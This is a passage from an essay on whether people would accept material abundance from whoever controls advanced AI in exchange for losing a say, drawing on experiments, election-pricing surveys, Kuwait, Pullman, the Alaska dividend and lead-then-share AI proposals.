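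Since the donations went to children rather than to the participants, this experiment provides little evidence about whether people would let an AI run their own lives. It is more relevant to public decisions, such as who should receive a scarce treatment. Citizens might let a controller's AI make such decisions to avoid responsibility for them, and then come to believe that it makes them well.

Delegating to an AI in an experiment also differs from living under someone who controls AI. In the $2 million scenario, the systems that make decisions for the recipients follow instructions that the controller can change at any time. A person who would refuse to let a director choose her doctor might let an AI do it without thinking about who controls the AI. Experimenters could test this by letting all participants delegate to the same AI and telling half of them that a stranger can rewrite its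 instructions. If that half delegated much less, it would suggest that people mind human power even when a machine exercises it.

### Power that is certain to stay unused

None of these experiments tests how people feel about power that is certain to stay unused. The partner who gets the right to choose picks a card, the agent who takes over runs the project, and the helper who steps in replaces the student's answer. Participants are therefore reacting to interference that happens or might happen. Pettit and Carter agree that people have reason to object to such interference, so the results can't settle their dispute about a master who would certainly never interfere.

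Even if Neri and Rommeswinkel's explanation were clearly confirmed, the dispute would remain open. Suppose the partner in their auction could see which card was better for the bidder and always picked it for him. He would get 75 points whatever she preferred for herself, so by their formula he would suffer no interference. If interference were all he disliked, he would not bid anything to stop her from choosing. Carter's measure would also be zero if she was certain to keep doing this whatever he did. But Pettit would say that the bidder still has something to object to, because his partner is like a kindly master.

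This case would be hard to recreate in a laboratory, because no participant can be certain that a stranger will never interfere. Experimenters could keep the chance of interference the same and vary whether anyone has the power to interfere. In one group, each participant would have a partner who could override her choices at will, and she would know that earlier partners had done so 1% of the time. In the other, a computer would replay the earlier partners' overrides, so she would face the same 1% risk but nobody could decide to override her choices. On Carter's view, participants should pay about the same to be rid of either risk. If they paid more to be rid of the partner, they would seem to mind the power itself. Some might prefer the partner, because they could hope to persuade a person to leave them alone.

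## Surveys on trading freedom or democracy for income

Surveys can ask about much bigger trades than laboratory experiments can, such as whether someone would live without elections for three times her income.

### Options that nobody needs

*Freedom counts* (Ferreira, Hanaki and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 4,902 people in ten countries. Participants compared two imaginary men who needed the same low-risk operation and four days in hospital. Each man could use only the hospitals in his insurance plan, which listed one to three hospitals with separate scores out of 100 for staff and comfort. For each of 15 pairs of plans, participants said which man had more freedom of choice, which hospital was best, and which plan was better overall.

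In one pair, both plans include the same two good hospitals, and Mr Yellow's also includes a terrible one that scores 20 for staff and 30 for comfort. Someone who cares only about outcomes should call the plans equally good, because Mr Yellow has no reason to use the third hospital. A participant who says Mr Yellow has both more freedom and the better plan seems to value freedom for its own sake. Ferreira and his colleagues applied the same test to every pair in which a participant thought one plan offered more freedom but the other plan's best hospital was at least as good.

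Among participants who faced such a conflict, 85% chose the freer plan at least once. Across all conflicts, participants chose it 48% of the time. Results were similar in all ten countries, which included China, Turkey and the United States.

Fewer people chose the freedom to pick among hospitals when it meant giving up a better one, and the share fell as the difference in quality grew. Among those who saw a conflict, 28% still preferred the plan with three hospitals when the other plan's single hospital was slightly better than each of them. When the single hospital was far better and the three were mediocre, 16% did. A defender of the $2 million scenario could argue from this that great material gains would outweigh a loss of freedom for most people.

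Because participants judged the plans for other people, they couldn't prefer the larger one in the hope of using it themselves. But we also don't learn what they would give up for their own freedom. Ferreira and colleagues interpret the answers as views about policy. They also describe an earlier laboratory experiment in which people chose for themselves and valued a menu less than its best item, perhaps because they feared making a mistake.

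Like the laboratory experiments, the survey is evidence against the theory that people care only about outcomes, but it offers little support for neo-republicanism. Ferreira and his colleagues left out freedom from other people's interference, and no one in the story has power over the patients. About two-thirds of participants judged freedom mainly by the number of options. By that standard, a payment of $2 million a year would make most people much freer, even if a controller could stop it at will.

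### The price of free elections

Adserà, Arenas and Boix (2023), in *Estimating the value of democracy relative to other institutional and economic outcomes*, asked people to choose between whole societies. They used a conjoint experiment, a survey in which respondents compare packages whose features vary at random. About 2,000 people in each of Brazil, France and the United States saw seven pairs of imaginary societies, chose one from each pair, and rated both from 0 to 10. The societies differed in six ways:

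- the respondent's own income;
- the country's average income;
- whether people chose the national government in free elections;
- whether there was a public health system;
- whether effort or personal connections mattered more for getting ahead;
- how unequal incomes were.

Since the features vary independently, the researchers can estimate how much each one adds to a society's rating. The price of free elections, as a percentage of the country's average income, is then

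100 × (effect of free elections) / (effect of one extra average income)

In the United States, free elections had 2.2 times the effect of one extra average income, so an American would need a raise of about 220% to be equally happy without them.

| | Brazil | France | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of free elections, as a share of average income | 168% | 236% | 219% |
| The same price in dollars a year, adjusted for living costs | $26,000 | $117,000 | $158,000 |
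| Price of a public health system, as a share of average income | 65% | 200% | 54% |

Chance could explain the differences in the first row. The differences in dollars are much larger because average incomes in the three countries differ so much. A controller could therefore win acceptance for much less money in a poor country than in a rich one.

These prices support the view that having a say matters a great deal. They are far higher than the 5% to 17% premiums in the laboratory, as we might expect when the decision is about a whole government. On the logarithmic welfare curve, a 219% raise implies that *s*, the welfare a person gets from having a say, is about 1.2, compared with 0.15 for the 16.7% laboratory premium.

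But $2 million a year is much more than any of these amounts. Average American income in the survey was $6,000 a month, or $72,000 a year, so an average earner would give up elections for about $230,000. Adserà and colleagues also simulated a vote between a democracy and an otherwise identical society without elections. At equal incomes, about 75% of respondents would choose the democracy. A majority of Americans would switch only if their own income and the country's both rose by about 500%, to $432,000 a year for the average earner. If we take these figures literally, most people would probably accept the $2 million.

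No respondent saw an offer anywhere near that large. The survey's incomes ranged only from 80% to 125% of the national average, so even the tripling is an extrapolation, and it assumes that each extra dollar is worth as much as the last.

### Eight countries and larger incomes

*The Value of Income, Safety and Elections across the World* (Adserà, Arenas and Boix, 2026), a discussion paper that has not been peer reviewed, reports results for eight countries from a later survey by the same researchers. This survey offered a wider range of incomes, from about a third of the national average to 2.8 times the average, and added a new feature, how often people were afraid to walk alone at night.

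| Country | Effect of free elections on the chance of choosing a society (percentage points) | Median price of elections, as a share of average income | Feature that best predicts choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argentina | 49 | 170% | Free elections |
| United States | about 25 | 119% | Free elections |
| Mexico | about 25 | 90% | Own income |
| South Africa | about 25 | 80% | Own income |
| Philippines | 19 | 67% | Own income |
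| India (cities) | 10 | 46% | Own income |
| Singapore | 15 | 41% | Safety |
| China (cities) | 9 | 27% | Own income |

People across countries put a similar value on income but differed widely on elections. Country of residence accounted for 54% of the explained variation in how much people valued elections, compared with 28% for income. Within countries, people who thought their fellow citizens weren't ready for democracy valued elections less.

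The American price is only about half what it was in the earlier survey, although the paper's abstract puts it at twice average income. Opinion may have changed between 2021 and 2025, but the survey design could also be responsible, since respondents who see bigger differences in income may pay more attention to income. If the design has this much effect, the price is at best a rough guide.

Chu, Williamson and Yeung (2025) found broader support for elections in *Are People Willing to Trade Away Democracy for Desirable Outcomes?*, which reports similar experiments in Egypt, India, Italy, Japan, Thailand and the United States, with personal wealth among the features. People in all six countries consistently gave priority to living somewhere safe with free and fair elections. In the other study, however, Indian respondents put income and safety ahead of elections.

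### Whether any sum would be enough

The 2026 paper, which covers a wider range of incomes, shows that extra income mattered less to respondents at higher incomes. Raising a respondent's income from half the national average to the full average added about half a point to a society's rating, while raising it from 2 to 2.5 times the average added almost nothing. Elections affected ratings about equally at high and low incomes, so respondents wanted more money to give them up at higher incomes. Respondents considering below-average incomes would give up elections for 20% to 50% of average income in most countries, while those considering above-average incomes generally wanted 50% to 100%.

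Within the range of incomes offered, going from the middle to the top raised a society's chance of being chosen by about 20 percentage points. Free elections raised it by 9 points in China, about 25 in the United States and 49 in Argentina. A typical respondent would therefore give up free elections to move from a middling income to a high one in China, but not in the United States or Argentina.

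If money stops mattering at about twice the average income, no payment could compensate many Americans for losing elections. The welfare curve with γ = 2 gives the same result, because someone who is already comfortable has little left to gain. On the logarithmic curve, a person with an income of $200,000 a year who needs a 219% raise to give up elections would accept about $640,000, so $2 million would be more than enough.

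The ceiling may not be real. The happiness surveys found that well-being keeps rising at incomes far above twice the average. Ratings in the 2026 survey stopped at 10, and respondents may have had trouble imagining what they would do with more money. Adserà and colleagues also found that people with higher actual incomes valued extra income more. They may have become rich because they care about money, or they may have discovered uses for it that others can't imagine. In the second case, people who have never been rich would underestimate how much $2 million a year could do for them.

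### The people who would take the money

In the 2023 survey, about a fifth of respondents leaned against democracy even without extra income in return, though only about 3% were strongly against it. This minority was larger among the young, the less educated and opponents of globalisation, and its members scored higher on scales of Machiavellianism and psychopathy. The estimate for each respondent is noisy because it comes from only 14 ratings. The same method implies that about 40% of French respondents would dislike living in a richer country even if they became richer too, which is hard to believe.

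Many others would accept for more ordinary reasons. Northwestern University (2026) describes a study in which Nisbet and Mortenson asked more than 600 Americans to trade democratic principles against economic security. Support for the principles fell substantially when the choice included economic hardship. This agrees with the finding that people ask for less money to give up elections when they are considering low incomes. The absolute-welfare view also predicts this, since extra money helps people most when they have little.

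A controller could also offer public services. In the 2023 simulation, a slight majority of French respondents preferred a society without elections that had public health care and rewarded effort to a democracy that did neither, even with no rise in income. Brazilians and Americans also wanted less inequality and higher incomes, three times as high in Brazil and four times as high in the United States. A controller that ended poverty and provided excellent medicine might therefore win wide acceptance well before it paid anyone $2 million.

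### What respondents thought they were giving up

The survey described the lack of democracy in a single line, "there are no free elections to choose the national government", so respondents had to imagine who ruled instead. Many may have pictured a dictator who jails his critics, in which case the price includes compensation for the risk of mistreatment. Adserà and colleagues argue that they largely isolated the intrinsic value of elections by varying income, health care and other outcomes separately. But they acknowledge that respondents may have seen elections as a way to protect those outcomes over time. They also didn't vary civil liberties.

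These prices, like the laboratory results, therefore can't settle the dispute about kindly masters. A survey could provide more relevant evidence by describing rulers who had always respected everyone's income and liberties, and varying only whether they had the power to stop respecting them.

Having free elections is also different from having a say over AI. A country could keep its elections while a foreign company decided what the most capable AI did, and its citizens' votes might then decide very little. But people might mind losing a say over AI much less than losing a say over taxes, policing and war.

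Stated choices can overstate or understate how much people value democracy. An American who turns down an imaginary raise of $158,000 loses nothing and may enjoy seeing herself as a supporter of democracy, so she might accept less if the offer were real. In China, some people may hesitate to say in an online survey that they want elections, so their answers could understate how much they value them. People may also put a low value on national elections because they have never voted in one.

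Even perfectly accurate prices wouldn't settle whether the trade was just, because abolishing elections takes the vote from everybody, including people who would refuse the price. If 60% of people thought $432,000 a year was enough, the other 40% would lose their vote for a sum they considered too low. Anderson thinks there are some freedoms that nobody can give up, even voluntarily. If the vote is one of them, she would object to the trade even if everyone agreed to it.

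## Populations that were well provided for and had no say

Citizens of the Gulf oil monarchies and residents of Pullman, a nineteenth-century company town in Illinois, have actually lived in comfort under people they couldn't remove, whereas survey respondents only imagined giving up elections for money. Alaskans can vote out their government, but it decides each year how much of the state's oil wealth to pay them. The experience of all three groups is evidence about how long good treatment lasts, what ends it, and what people think of their position while it lasts.

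### Governments that live on oil

Most governments depend on taxes, and people who pay taxes can demand a say in return. *Rentier-state theory* describes what happens when a government has another source of money. The economist Hossein Mahdavy described the pattern in Iran in 1970, and Hazem Beblawi and Giacomo Luciani applied it to the Arab states in 1987. A rentier state gets most of its income from abroad by selling something like oil for far more than it costs to extract. A small workforce produces the oil, the government collects the money, and most citizens take part only by receiving and spending what it hands out.

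Suppose a government raises T in taxes and R in oil revenue. If every citizen refused to pay, the fraction of its income it would lose is

T / (T + R)

Kuwait has no personal income tax, so its citizens have almost no bargaining power as taxpayers. Rulers of oil states can also spend the revenue on public jobs, free health care and cheap housing to win support, and on police in case that fails. Workers would lose bargaining power in a similar way in Restrepo's model of AI, where labour's share of output shrinks.

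Political scientists disagree about how much oil hinders democracy. Michael Ross (2001) compared 113 countries and found that oil exporters were less democratic than similar countries without oil. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) followed countries over much longer periods and found that growing dependence on oil generally didn't make them less democratic. The Gulf monarchies might have stayed monarchies without oil. Kuwait only partly fits the theory that oil hinders democracy, because for most of the time since 1963 it had an elected National Assembly that could question ministers and vote them out, though it couldn't remove the emir.

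People in these countries rate their lives highly. The World Happiness Report for 2024, which averaged survey answers from 2021 to 2023, ranked Kuwait 13th of 143 countries, with a mean rating of about 7.0 out of 10. A defender of the absolute-welfare view could point out that people in the United Arab Emirates, where citizens have almost no say in national government, rated their lives as highly as Americans did, at 6.7.

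This is evidence that people can live well without a vote, though the comparison is rough. Most residents of both Gulf countries are foreigners, and the averages include some of them. Kuwait also scored higher than the other Gulf monarchies in the ranking at a time when its citizens had the strongest parliament in the region. One country proves little, but not all the Gulf figures suggest that having a say in government is unimportant.

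### Kuwait takes away citizenship

In May 2024 the emir dissolved the National Assembly and suspended parts of the constitution. The government then began to withdraw citizenship from large numbers of people. Counts of how many differ:

- More than 50,000 people had lost citizenship by August 2025, about 3.3% of 1.5 million citizens, according to WJWC's *Kuwait's Citizenship Revocation Crisis*, a report by a group that campaigns for press freedom.
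- The total reached 71,059 by 15 April 2026, according to New Lines Magazine's *Kuwait Is Stripping Its People of Citizenship at an Unprecedented Rate*, which relies on a media tracker's count of decrees in the official gazette. That would be 4.7% of citizens.
- Between 250,000 and 300,000 people could be affected once spouses, children and grandchildren are included. This is one Kuwaiti academic's estimate, which the rights group ADHRB repeats in *Kuwait's citizenship law overhaul amid mass revocations and growing human rights concerns* (2026).

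Kuwait has continued to withdraw citizenship. The gazette named 2,192 people on one occasion in June (The National, *Kuwait revokes citizenship of more than 2000 people in latest crackdown*, 2026). Another 415 people lost citizenship in October, including the billionaire Mahmoud Haidar (The National, *Kuwait revokes citizenship of 415 people in latest crackdown*, 2026). Even wealth far beyond an income of $2 million a year did not protect him.

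Kuwait withdraws citizenship under a 1959 nationality decree, which the government has amended several times since 2024. Usually, the interior minister recommends a withdrawal, the cabinet approves it, and a decree puts it into effect (Soomro, 2026, *Kuwait revokes citizenship of 30 individuals in latest review*). The minister also chairs the committee that investigates citizenship, which can itself declare that people have lost it. One ground for losing citizenship is having acquired another nationality, according to ARY News' *Kuwait revokes citizenship of 2,193 in new decrees*. A December 2024 amendment also allows "modern scientific methods", including DNA tests. Anonymous sources told New Lines Magazine that officials had taken samples by force, and that people whose results contradicted their documents lost their citizenship, as did their descendants.

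The government says it is modernising the law and protecting national identity, and it has introduced new penalties for fraud. Some of the files may well be fraudulent, but outsiders can't tell how many because the gazette gave no specific legal grounds for the June withdrawals.

People who lose Kuwaiti citizenship can also lose their passports, identity documents, state services and public-sector jobs. Middle East Eye reports that as many as two-thirds of them are divorced or widowed women who had given up another nationality to become Kuwaiti. Many became stateless, had no access to state schools or health care, and could not own property. One of them, Iman, grew up in Kuwait and became a citizen through marriage in 2006. She divorced her husband in 2013 after he abused her, and in December 2024 she found her name on the government's list of people losing their citizenship.

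For a time, affected women could appeal to a grievance committee. The Gulf Centre for Human Rights' *Citizens' rights continue to deteriorate as government escalates stripping of nationality* reports that the conditions gave them a year from June 2025 to show that they were recovering their old passports. In 2026 the government issued Decree-Law 52, which strengthened the state's authority over citizenship, according to bne IntelliNews' *Kuwait citizenship purge tops 50,000 as new decree tightens revocation rules* (2026). ADHRB says that the decree also sharply restricted the courts' power to review such decisions.

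Some people seem to have lost their citizenship for criticising the government. GCHR's *Authorities continue to use nationality as a political weapon against dissidents* describes the case of Al-Hussainan, a critic who delivered a letter to the Kuwaiti embassy in London in July 2026, asking the emir for justice for herself and her relatives. That evening she learned that she had lost her citizenship too. The next day she wrote, "Since when does attacking the government lead to the revocation of citizenship?"

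The whole family of another critic, Fawaz Al-Kathiri, lost their citizenship, according to GCHR's *Kuwaiti citizenship revoked from family of political dissident Fawaz Al-Kathiri*. A source close to the family said the interior minister had threatened Al-Kathiri's father with this punishment five times unless he silenced his son. These accounts come from a campaigning organisation and the people affected, but they describe the sort of pressure that Carter counts as a loss of freedom.

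Kuwait changed who was a citizen without cutting the benefits that citizens received. A controller of AI could likewise keep paying $2 million a year to everyone entitled to it, while deciding who is entitled.

Kuwait is a mixed case on the probability view. If 4.7% of citizens lost their status in about two years, the average risk was over 2% a year. At less than half that rate, about 1% a year, a person would have an even chance of keeping their citizenship for seventy years. But the risk was far lower in earlier decades, and it now falls mostly on particular groups. Anyone who estimated Iman's risk in 2014 from the government's past treatment of people like her would have badly underestimated it.

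### The model town of Pullman

The railway-car manufacturer George Pullman began building a town for his workers near Chicago in about 1880. By September 1884, it had 8,203 residents. The economist Richard Ely visited for ten days and described the town in *Pullman*, a February 1885 article. He was sympathetic to reform and wanted to know whether other employers should copy the town.

Ely admired much of the town. Even the humblest flats had running water, gas and toilets, and he estimated that rents were about three-fifths of Chicago's. The town had a theatre, a library of 6,000 books and well-kept streets. About seven residents in a thousand died each year, compared with fifteen in the rest of the township. The company gave full pay to most workers who were temporarily injured, and found easier jobs for some who were permanently disabled. Unskilled labourers on $1.30 a day still struggled,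 but most skilled workers told him that they were fairly satisfied with their pay. Some people who left the town unhappy came back because they missed its comforts.

But the Pullman company owned all the town's land and buildings, including the only church, which stood empty because no congregation could afford the rent. It could end any tenancy at ten days' notice without giving a reason. Three-quarters of the town's labourers worked for it, and many others worked for firms in which it had an interest, so a resident who displeased it might lose both job and home. Ely complained that for the resident of Pullman "everything is done for him, nothing by him". When some workers tried to set up their own accident insurance scheme, the company discouraged it.

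Residents wouldn't criticise the company openly. Many believed its spies were watching them, and in ten days Ely couldn't find anyone willing to publish a complaint under their own name. He resorted to taking his wife's boots to one shoemaker after another to have the buttons sewn on, because the errand let him chat freely. One woman told him living in Pullman was like "camping out", because families came and went so quickly.

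Ely called the arrangement "benevolent, well wishing feudalism". He objected that the residents were at the company's mercy whether it used its power rightly or wrongly, which is close to Pettit's view, and that such power harms the character of both sides. He also predicted that those who held it would abuse it "in the hour of temptation and pressure". He suggested giving workers elected committees, as a French manufacturer had done, and making sure the town didn't depend on one man's life.

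During the depression that began in 1893, the company cut wages by about 25% on average between September 1893 and May 1894, according to the United States Strike Commission's *The Pullman Strike*, extracts from the report of a federal inquiry. It didn't reduce managers' salaries or the rents. On Ely's earlier figures, a mechanic who earned $2.50 a day, worked 26 days a month and paid $17 a month for a five-room cottage would have spent 26% of his wages on rent before such a cut and 35% after it.

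The commission put rents at 20–25% above those for similar accommodation in Chicago, leaving aside the town's beauty and sanitation, which contradicts Ely's figure. Rents in the town and in Chicago may have diverged over nine years, and Ely, who judged "all things considered", may have credited the company for features the commission left out. The commission thought such features were worth little to people who lacked bread.

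In *The Strike at Pullman*, the company maintained that its residents were merely tenants, subject to Chicago's ordinances and free to shop where they liked. The commission was not convinced that residents were free to live elsewhere, because workers believed the company favoured its tenants when jobs were scarce.

On 10 May 1894 the workers' unions voted to strike. The company twice refused a Chicago civic group's appeals for arbitration. In *Testimony before the U.S. Strike Commission*, Pullman said the amount at stake made no difference, since this was a matter the company "should decide for itself". He also agreed that the company as a whole had made money that year. Railway workers across the country then boycotted his cars, and the federal government sent troops. On 7 July national guardsmen killed up to 30 people, according to a park brochure archived at NPS History. By August the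 workers were returning on condition that they never join a union again. The National Park Service's *The Pullman Story Part 2* notes that the company made little effort to evict residents or collect overdue rent, though many residents were destitute.

Pullman ran the town until he died in 1897. A year later, in *People ex rel. Moloney v. Pullman's Palace-Car Co*, the Illinois Supreme Court held that the company had no right to own the town. The company's charter allowed it to make railway cars, and the judges thought private builders would have housed its workers. They accepted that the company might have acted partly from charity, but held that it was against public policy for one company to own all of a town's streets, schools, shops and homes.

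The three dissenting judges in *People ex rel. Moloney v. Pullman's Palace Car Co* listed the parks, recreation grounds and library rooms that the company had provided free of charge. The ruling depended on the charter, so it is only modest evidence that the majority thought such power wrong in itself. The state's attorney general had also brought the case, so the residents' release still depended on someone else's decision. The Historic Pullman Foundation's *The History of Pullman* says all the homes were in private hands by 1907, while the Newberry Library's *John McLean* (2021) says sales only began that year.

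### The Alaska dividend

Alaska pays an equal sum each year to nearly everyone who has lived there for a full calendar year. In 1976 voters amended the state constitution to put at least a quarter of certain oil and mineral revenues into the Alaska Permanent Fund. The state may invest the fund's principal but can't spend it without another amendment. The income is different, and since 1982 it has paid for the dividend. Alaska Supreme Court's *Wielechowski v. State of Alaska* (2017) sets out the formula then in the statute:

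dividend = ½ × 21% × (net income of the last five years) ÷ (number of eligible residents)

An earlier plan would have paid more to people who had lived in Alaska longer, but the United States Supreme Court struck it down because it treated residents unequally.

In May 2016 Alaska's legislature approved an estimated $1.362 billion for the dividend, in line with the formula. In June Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half, leaving $695.65 million. Legislators could have restored the money with a three-quarters majority, but they met in July without voting to do so. Each eligible Alaskan received $1,022 instead of about $2,000, so a family of four lost roughly $3,900. According to the Associated Press (2017), Walker called the veto his hardest decision as governor and said he made it so that there would be dividends in the future.

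State senator Bill Wielechowski and two former legislators sued. Alaska's constitution generally forbids the state to reserve revenue for a particular purpose, so that each year's legislature and governor remain free to decide on spending. But the 1976 amendment required the fund's income to go into the state's general account "unless otherwise provided by law". The plaintiffs argued that the dividend statute was such a law, so the state had to pay the dividend automatically and the governor had nothing to veto (Anchorage Daily News, *Alaska Supreme Court upholds Gov. Walker's 2016 veto*, 2017).

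The court ruled against them in August 2017. It read the phrase as letting the legislature keep the income in a different account, but not promise it to anyone in advance. The judges found no sign that legislators or voters in 1976 had intended such a large change. Alaska's constitution protected the savings, but the dividend would have to compete with other state programmes for money every year unless voters amended the constitution again.

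Alaskans could also respond through elections. Walker ran for re-election in 2018 but withdrew shortly before the vote, and the winner, Mike Dunleavy, had promised to pay the full dividend. He couldn't do so without the legislature, so even electing a governor who supported full payment didn't make the formula binding.

### How the cases compare

| | Kuwait | Pullman | Alaska |
|---|---|---|---|
| How well people lived | High life ratings and generous state benefits | Better housing and health than nearby, but unskilled workers struggled | An ordinary American income plus the dividend |
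| Whether provision lasted | For decades for most citizens, until tens of thousands lost it after 2024 | About ten years, until the wage cuts of 1893 | Yes, but the governor halved it in 2016 |
| Who could contest a cut | Some women, before a committee; courts now have little power to intervene | Workers, by striking; the company refused arbitration | Legislators, residents in court, and voters |
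| What recipients said | Content in surveys, though critics risk punishment | Praise for the houses, and complaints only in private | Open criticism and a lawsuit |

More generous payments did not come with more security. Alaskans received the least of these populations but had the most ways to challenge their payer. They still lost half the money, and being able to challenge the cut was no consolation to a family that had counted on it. On the absolute-welfare view, losing $979 to an elected governor is as bad as losing it to a dictator. Pettit would see a difference, because Walker had to defend the veto in public and in court, and voters could replace him.

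Alaskans were also safer because they depended on the state for only a small part of their income. A resident of Pullman relied on one company for work and housing, and a Kuwaiti who lost citizenship could lose almost everything else with it. The dependence of recipients in the $2 million scenario would be closer to the Kuwaiti's.

People's own accounts of their position offer some support to both sides of the dispute. The residents Ely spoke to liked their houses and resented the company, and some returned after leaving. A defender of AI abundance can say that comfort mattered more to them than independence, at least compared with the alternatives they had. But Ely would have heard mostly praise if he had asked only for opinions people were willing to sign. Life ratings are less affected by this reluctance to criticize openly, since people can say they are satisfied without mentioning the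 government, but a high rating doesn't show whether they would also like a say.

Historians can't estimate from three selected cases how often such provision fails. They would have to count all such populations, including those whose rulers simply went on paying them. Most citizens of Kuwait and the other richer Gulf monarchies, for example, have kept their benefits for half a century. Uneventful cases like these tend to attract less attention, while two of the three selected here are well known partly because of a dramatic conflict.

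The people in charge also depended on other people in ways that someone who controls AI might not. Pullman built good houses because he wanted skilled workers, and the strike kept his shops closed until August 1894. Walker needed votes, and Kuwait's government needs officials to search its files and police to enforce its decisions.

The cases may exaggerate the danger in one respect. Pullman cut wages when demand for railway cars collapsed, and Walker cut the dividend because he feared the state would run short of money. Neither reason would be likely to arise if everyone were materially rich. Kuwait's stated reasons, however, were fraud and national identity, and a controller with unlimited money could still decide that some people didn't belong.

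## What lead-then-share proposals would share

Pullman's residents and Kuwait's citizens could live well for as long as somebody else chose to provide for them. Lead-then-share proposals would put much of the world in a similar position, at least for a time. The leader could share four different things:

- *income*, such as cash payments or a fund for poor countries;
- *products*, such as new medicines, or an AI system that people use on the leader's terms;
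- *the technology itself*, such as advanced chips or a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI model, which anyone with a copy and enough computers can run);
- *decisions* about what the most capable AI does.

Sharing income or products is benefit sharing. Sharing decisions is power sharing if the other parties can outvote or veto the leader, and sharing technology is power sharing if it lets a country use AI without the leader's permission.

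### A coalition of democracies

The best-known proposal comes from Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He calls it an "entente strategy", after a paper that the research organisation RAND was preparing, and it has four steps:

1. A coalition of democracies gains a clear lead in AI, even if only a temporary one, by building quickly, securing its supply of chips and keeping chips from its rivals.
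2. It uses AI to achieve military superiority.
3. It offers the benefits of AI to more and more countries, which in return support its strategy of promoting democracy.
4. Its remaining rivals, now isolated, find that they are better off giving up the competition, accepting the benefits and avoiding a fight with a stronger opponent.

Amodei compares the offer to Atoms for Peace, an American programme of the 1950s that gave other countries civilian nuclear technology. The democracies would "set the terms" on which powerful AI arrives. Countries that joined later would receive benefits, but he describes no vote or veto for them. He also hopes the coalition could turn its lead into "a durable advantage", so the inequality might last.

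He is more specific about the benefits. He thinks perhaps half of AI's improvements in health could reach even the poorest countries within five to ten years. His "dream scenario" for developing economies is growth of 20% a year. Sub-Saharan Africa now produces about $2,000 per person. If its population stayed the same, output per person would grow at that rate to about $12,000 in ten years, today's American level of $75,000 in 20, and $2 million in 38.

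Amodei writes that it would be "a terrible moral failure" if AI enriched developed countries and did little for the rest. This is hard to reconcile with the third step of the entente, in which the coalition offers benefits in exchange for support. The offer gives a government a reason to support the coalition only if the coalition would withhold something from governments that refuse. Sending a malaria vaccine to everyone would therefore win no support, while sending it only to supporters would let children die because of their government's foreign policy. Amodei doesn't say which benefits the coalition would withhold.

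One of his ideas is that democracies could provide AI services that dictators can't block, including an expert adviser on peaceful resistance for anyone with a phone. This would shift some power from dictators to their subjects, but the coalition would lose none of its own.

### What Amodei has written since

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, Amodei still wants democracies to lead, but he worries more about what they might do with the lead. Among the actors who might misuse AI to seize power, he ranks the Chinese Communist Party first, democracies with advanced AI second, and AI companies fourth. He would ban governments from using AI for domestic mass surveillance and propaganda, and suggests that branches of government other than the executive may need to oversee autonomous weapons.

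Amodei also says a lead might last because each generation of AI can help build the next, so whoever is ahead may pull further ahead. He gives this as a reason to make sure that no autocracy takes the lead first. But a democracy's lead could grow in the same way, which makes it harder to plan for a lead that is "just temporary".

On money, he recommends progressive taxes and more philanthropy, and says that all of Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. He says people at the forefront of the AI boom should be willing to give away "both their wealth and their power". His proposals for giving away wealth are fairly concrete, but on power he mostly suggests limits, such as public commitments by AI companies not to stockpile military hardware or manipulate public opinion. These are promises not to abuse power, and a company could keep them without giving any of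 its power away.

Amodei returned to the coalition in June 2026, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. The coalition's members would freely share chips and chipmaking machines, defend one another, and coordinate safety rules and income support. They would also align their rules for approving medicines, which could bring new drugs to developing countries sooner. Of his three essays, this one proposes the most access to the technology itself, though only for members.

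Each member would keep "full authority over its own affairs". That would protect it from interference at home but wouldn't give it a say in the coalition's decisions. A small member could set its own taxes and still have no influence over how the largest member trained its models or used its drones. Countries that are less naturally aligned could join once they met the coalition's standards. Amodei doesn't explain how the coalition would set those standards, or whether later members could change them.

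Citizens of the leading democracies would get considerably more. Outside assessors would test the most powerful models, and the government could block dangerous ones. Courts or a legal panel might be able to switch off autonomous weapons. Anyone facing legal or regulatory action by the government would have a right to AI at least as capable as the government's own, so that they could check the AI analysis behind a decision. Foreigners affected by the same government's AI would have none of these protections.

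Anthropic took a similar position in its statement on the 2025 AI summit in Paris. It wanted democracies to keep the lead and governments to eventually ensure that everyone shares in AI's economic benefits, but it did not propose that everyone share in decisions about AI.

### Benefits as a bargaining tool

*Sharing the AI Windfall*, an essay on AI governance, argues that the US government should share benefits partly out of self-interest. The government could use them to persuade other states to join a coalition on safe AI. It could also use them to secure its own lead, for example by offering a competitor defensive AI tools in return for a promise to stop developing the most dangerous systems.

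The essay lists many things the United States could offer, including aid, direct payments to foreign citizens, protection in war and access to American AI. Most of them wouldn't cost the country its lead. The government could make access to AI safer for itself in several ways:

- share a system built for one purpose, such as medicine, instead of a general one;
- share models one to three generations behind the best;
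- filter the answers, or monitor how people use the system;
- limit its speed or the number of copies;
- keep the ability to cut off access at any time.

These restrictions are sensible if the main danger is misuse, but they also make recipients more dependent. If a country relied on a US model to run its hospitals, the US government could cut off access overnight, so the country would find it hard to refuse US requests.

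The United States could also offer "seats at the table". Other states might help design safety tests, send scientists to work on safety research, join ethics commissions, or contribute to decisions about when to use a new system. The essay treats seats with real decision-making power as power sharing and doesn't rule them out. It argues that ordinary benefits might not persuade China to stop developing advanced AI, because China would fear that the United States could later break the deal and keep everything. China might even attack American data centres first, and preventing this might require giving it a share of power.

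On this reasoning, states get power in proportion to what they can threaten or withhold. China could bargain for a veto, and Taiwan, which makes most of the best chips, could bargain for protection. A poor country with no AI programme would have little to trade for a seat, although the leader's decisions might affect it as much as anyone.

The essay also suggests that the United States could build AI that refuses certain commands to threaten other states. This would give those states nothing to spend or use, but it would limit what the United States could do to them. Even a neo-republican could count this as protection, provided the United States couldn't remove the limit. If American engineers could retrain the system in a week, the other states would still depend on the United States choosing to keep the limit.

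Very large payments can also shift power if the leader can't take them back. At a 5% return, someone who owned $40 million outright would receive $2 million a year without needing further transfers. The leader would find her harder to pressure than someone who relied on a monthly transfer, though it would still decide what AI she could buy.

### What a windfall clause would pay

Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed the Windfall Clause in 2020. Under such a clause, an AI company promises in advance to give away part of its profits if they ever become extraordinarily large. The trigger is a share of the world's total output, so the promise costs the company nothing while its profits are of an ordinary size. In a simple version, the yearly payment is

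r × (P − t × W)

where P is the company's profit, W is world output, t is the share of world output at which payments begin, and r is the share of any further profit that the company gives away.

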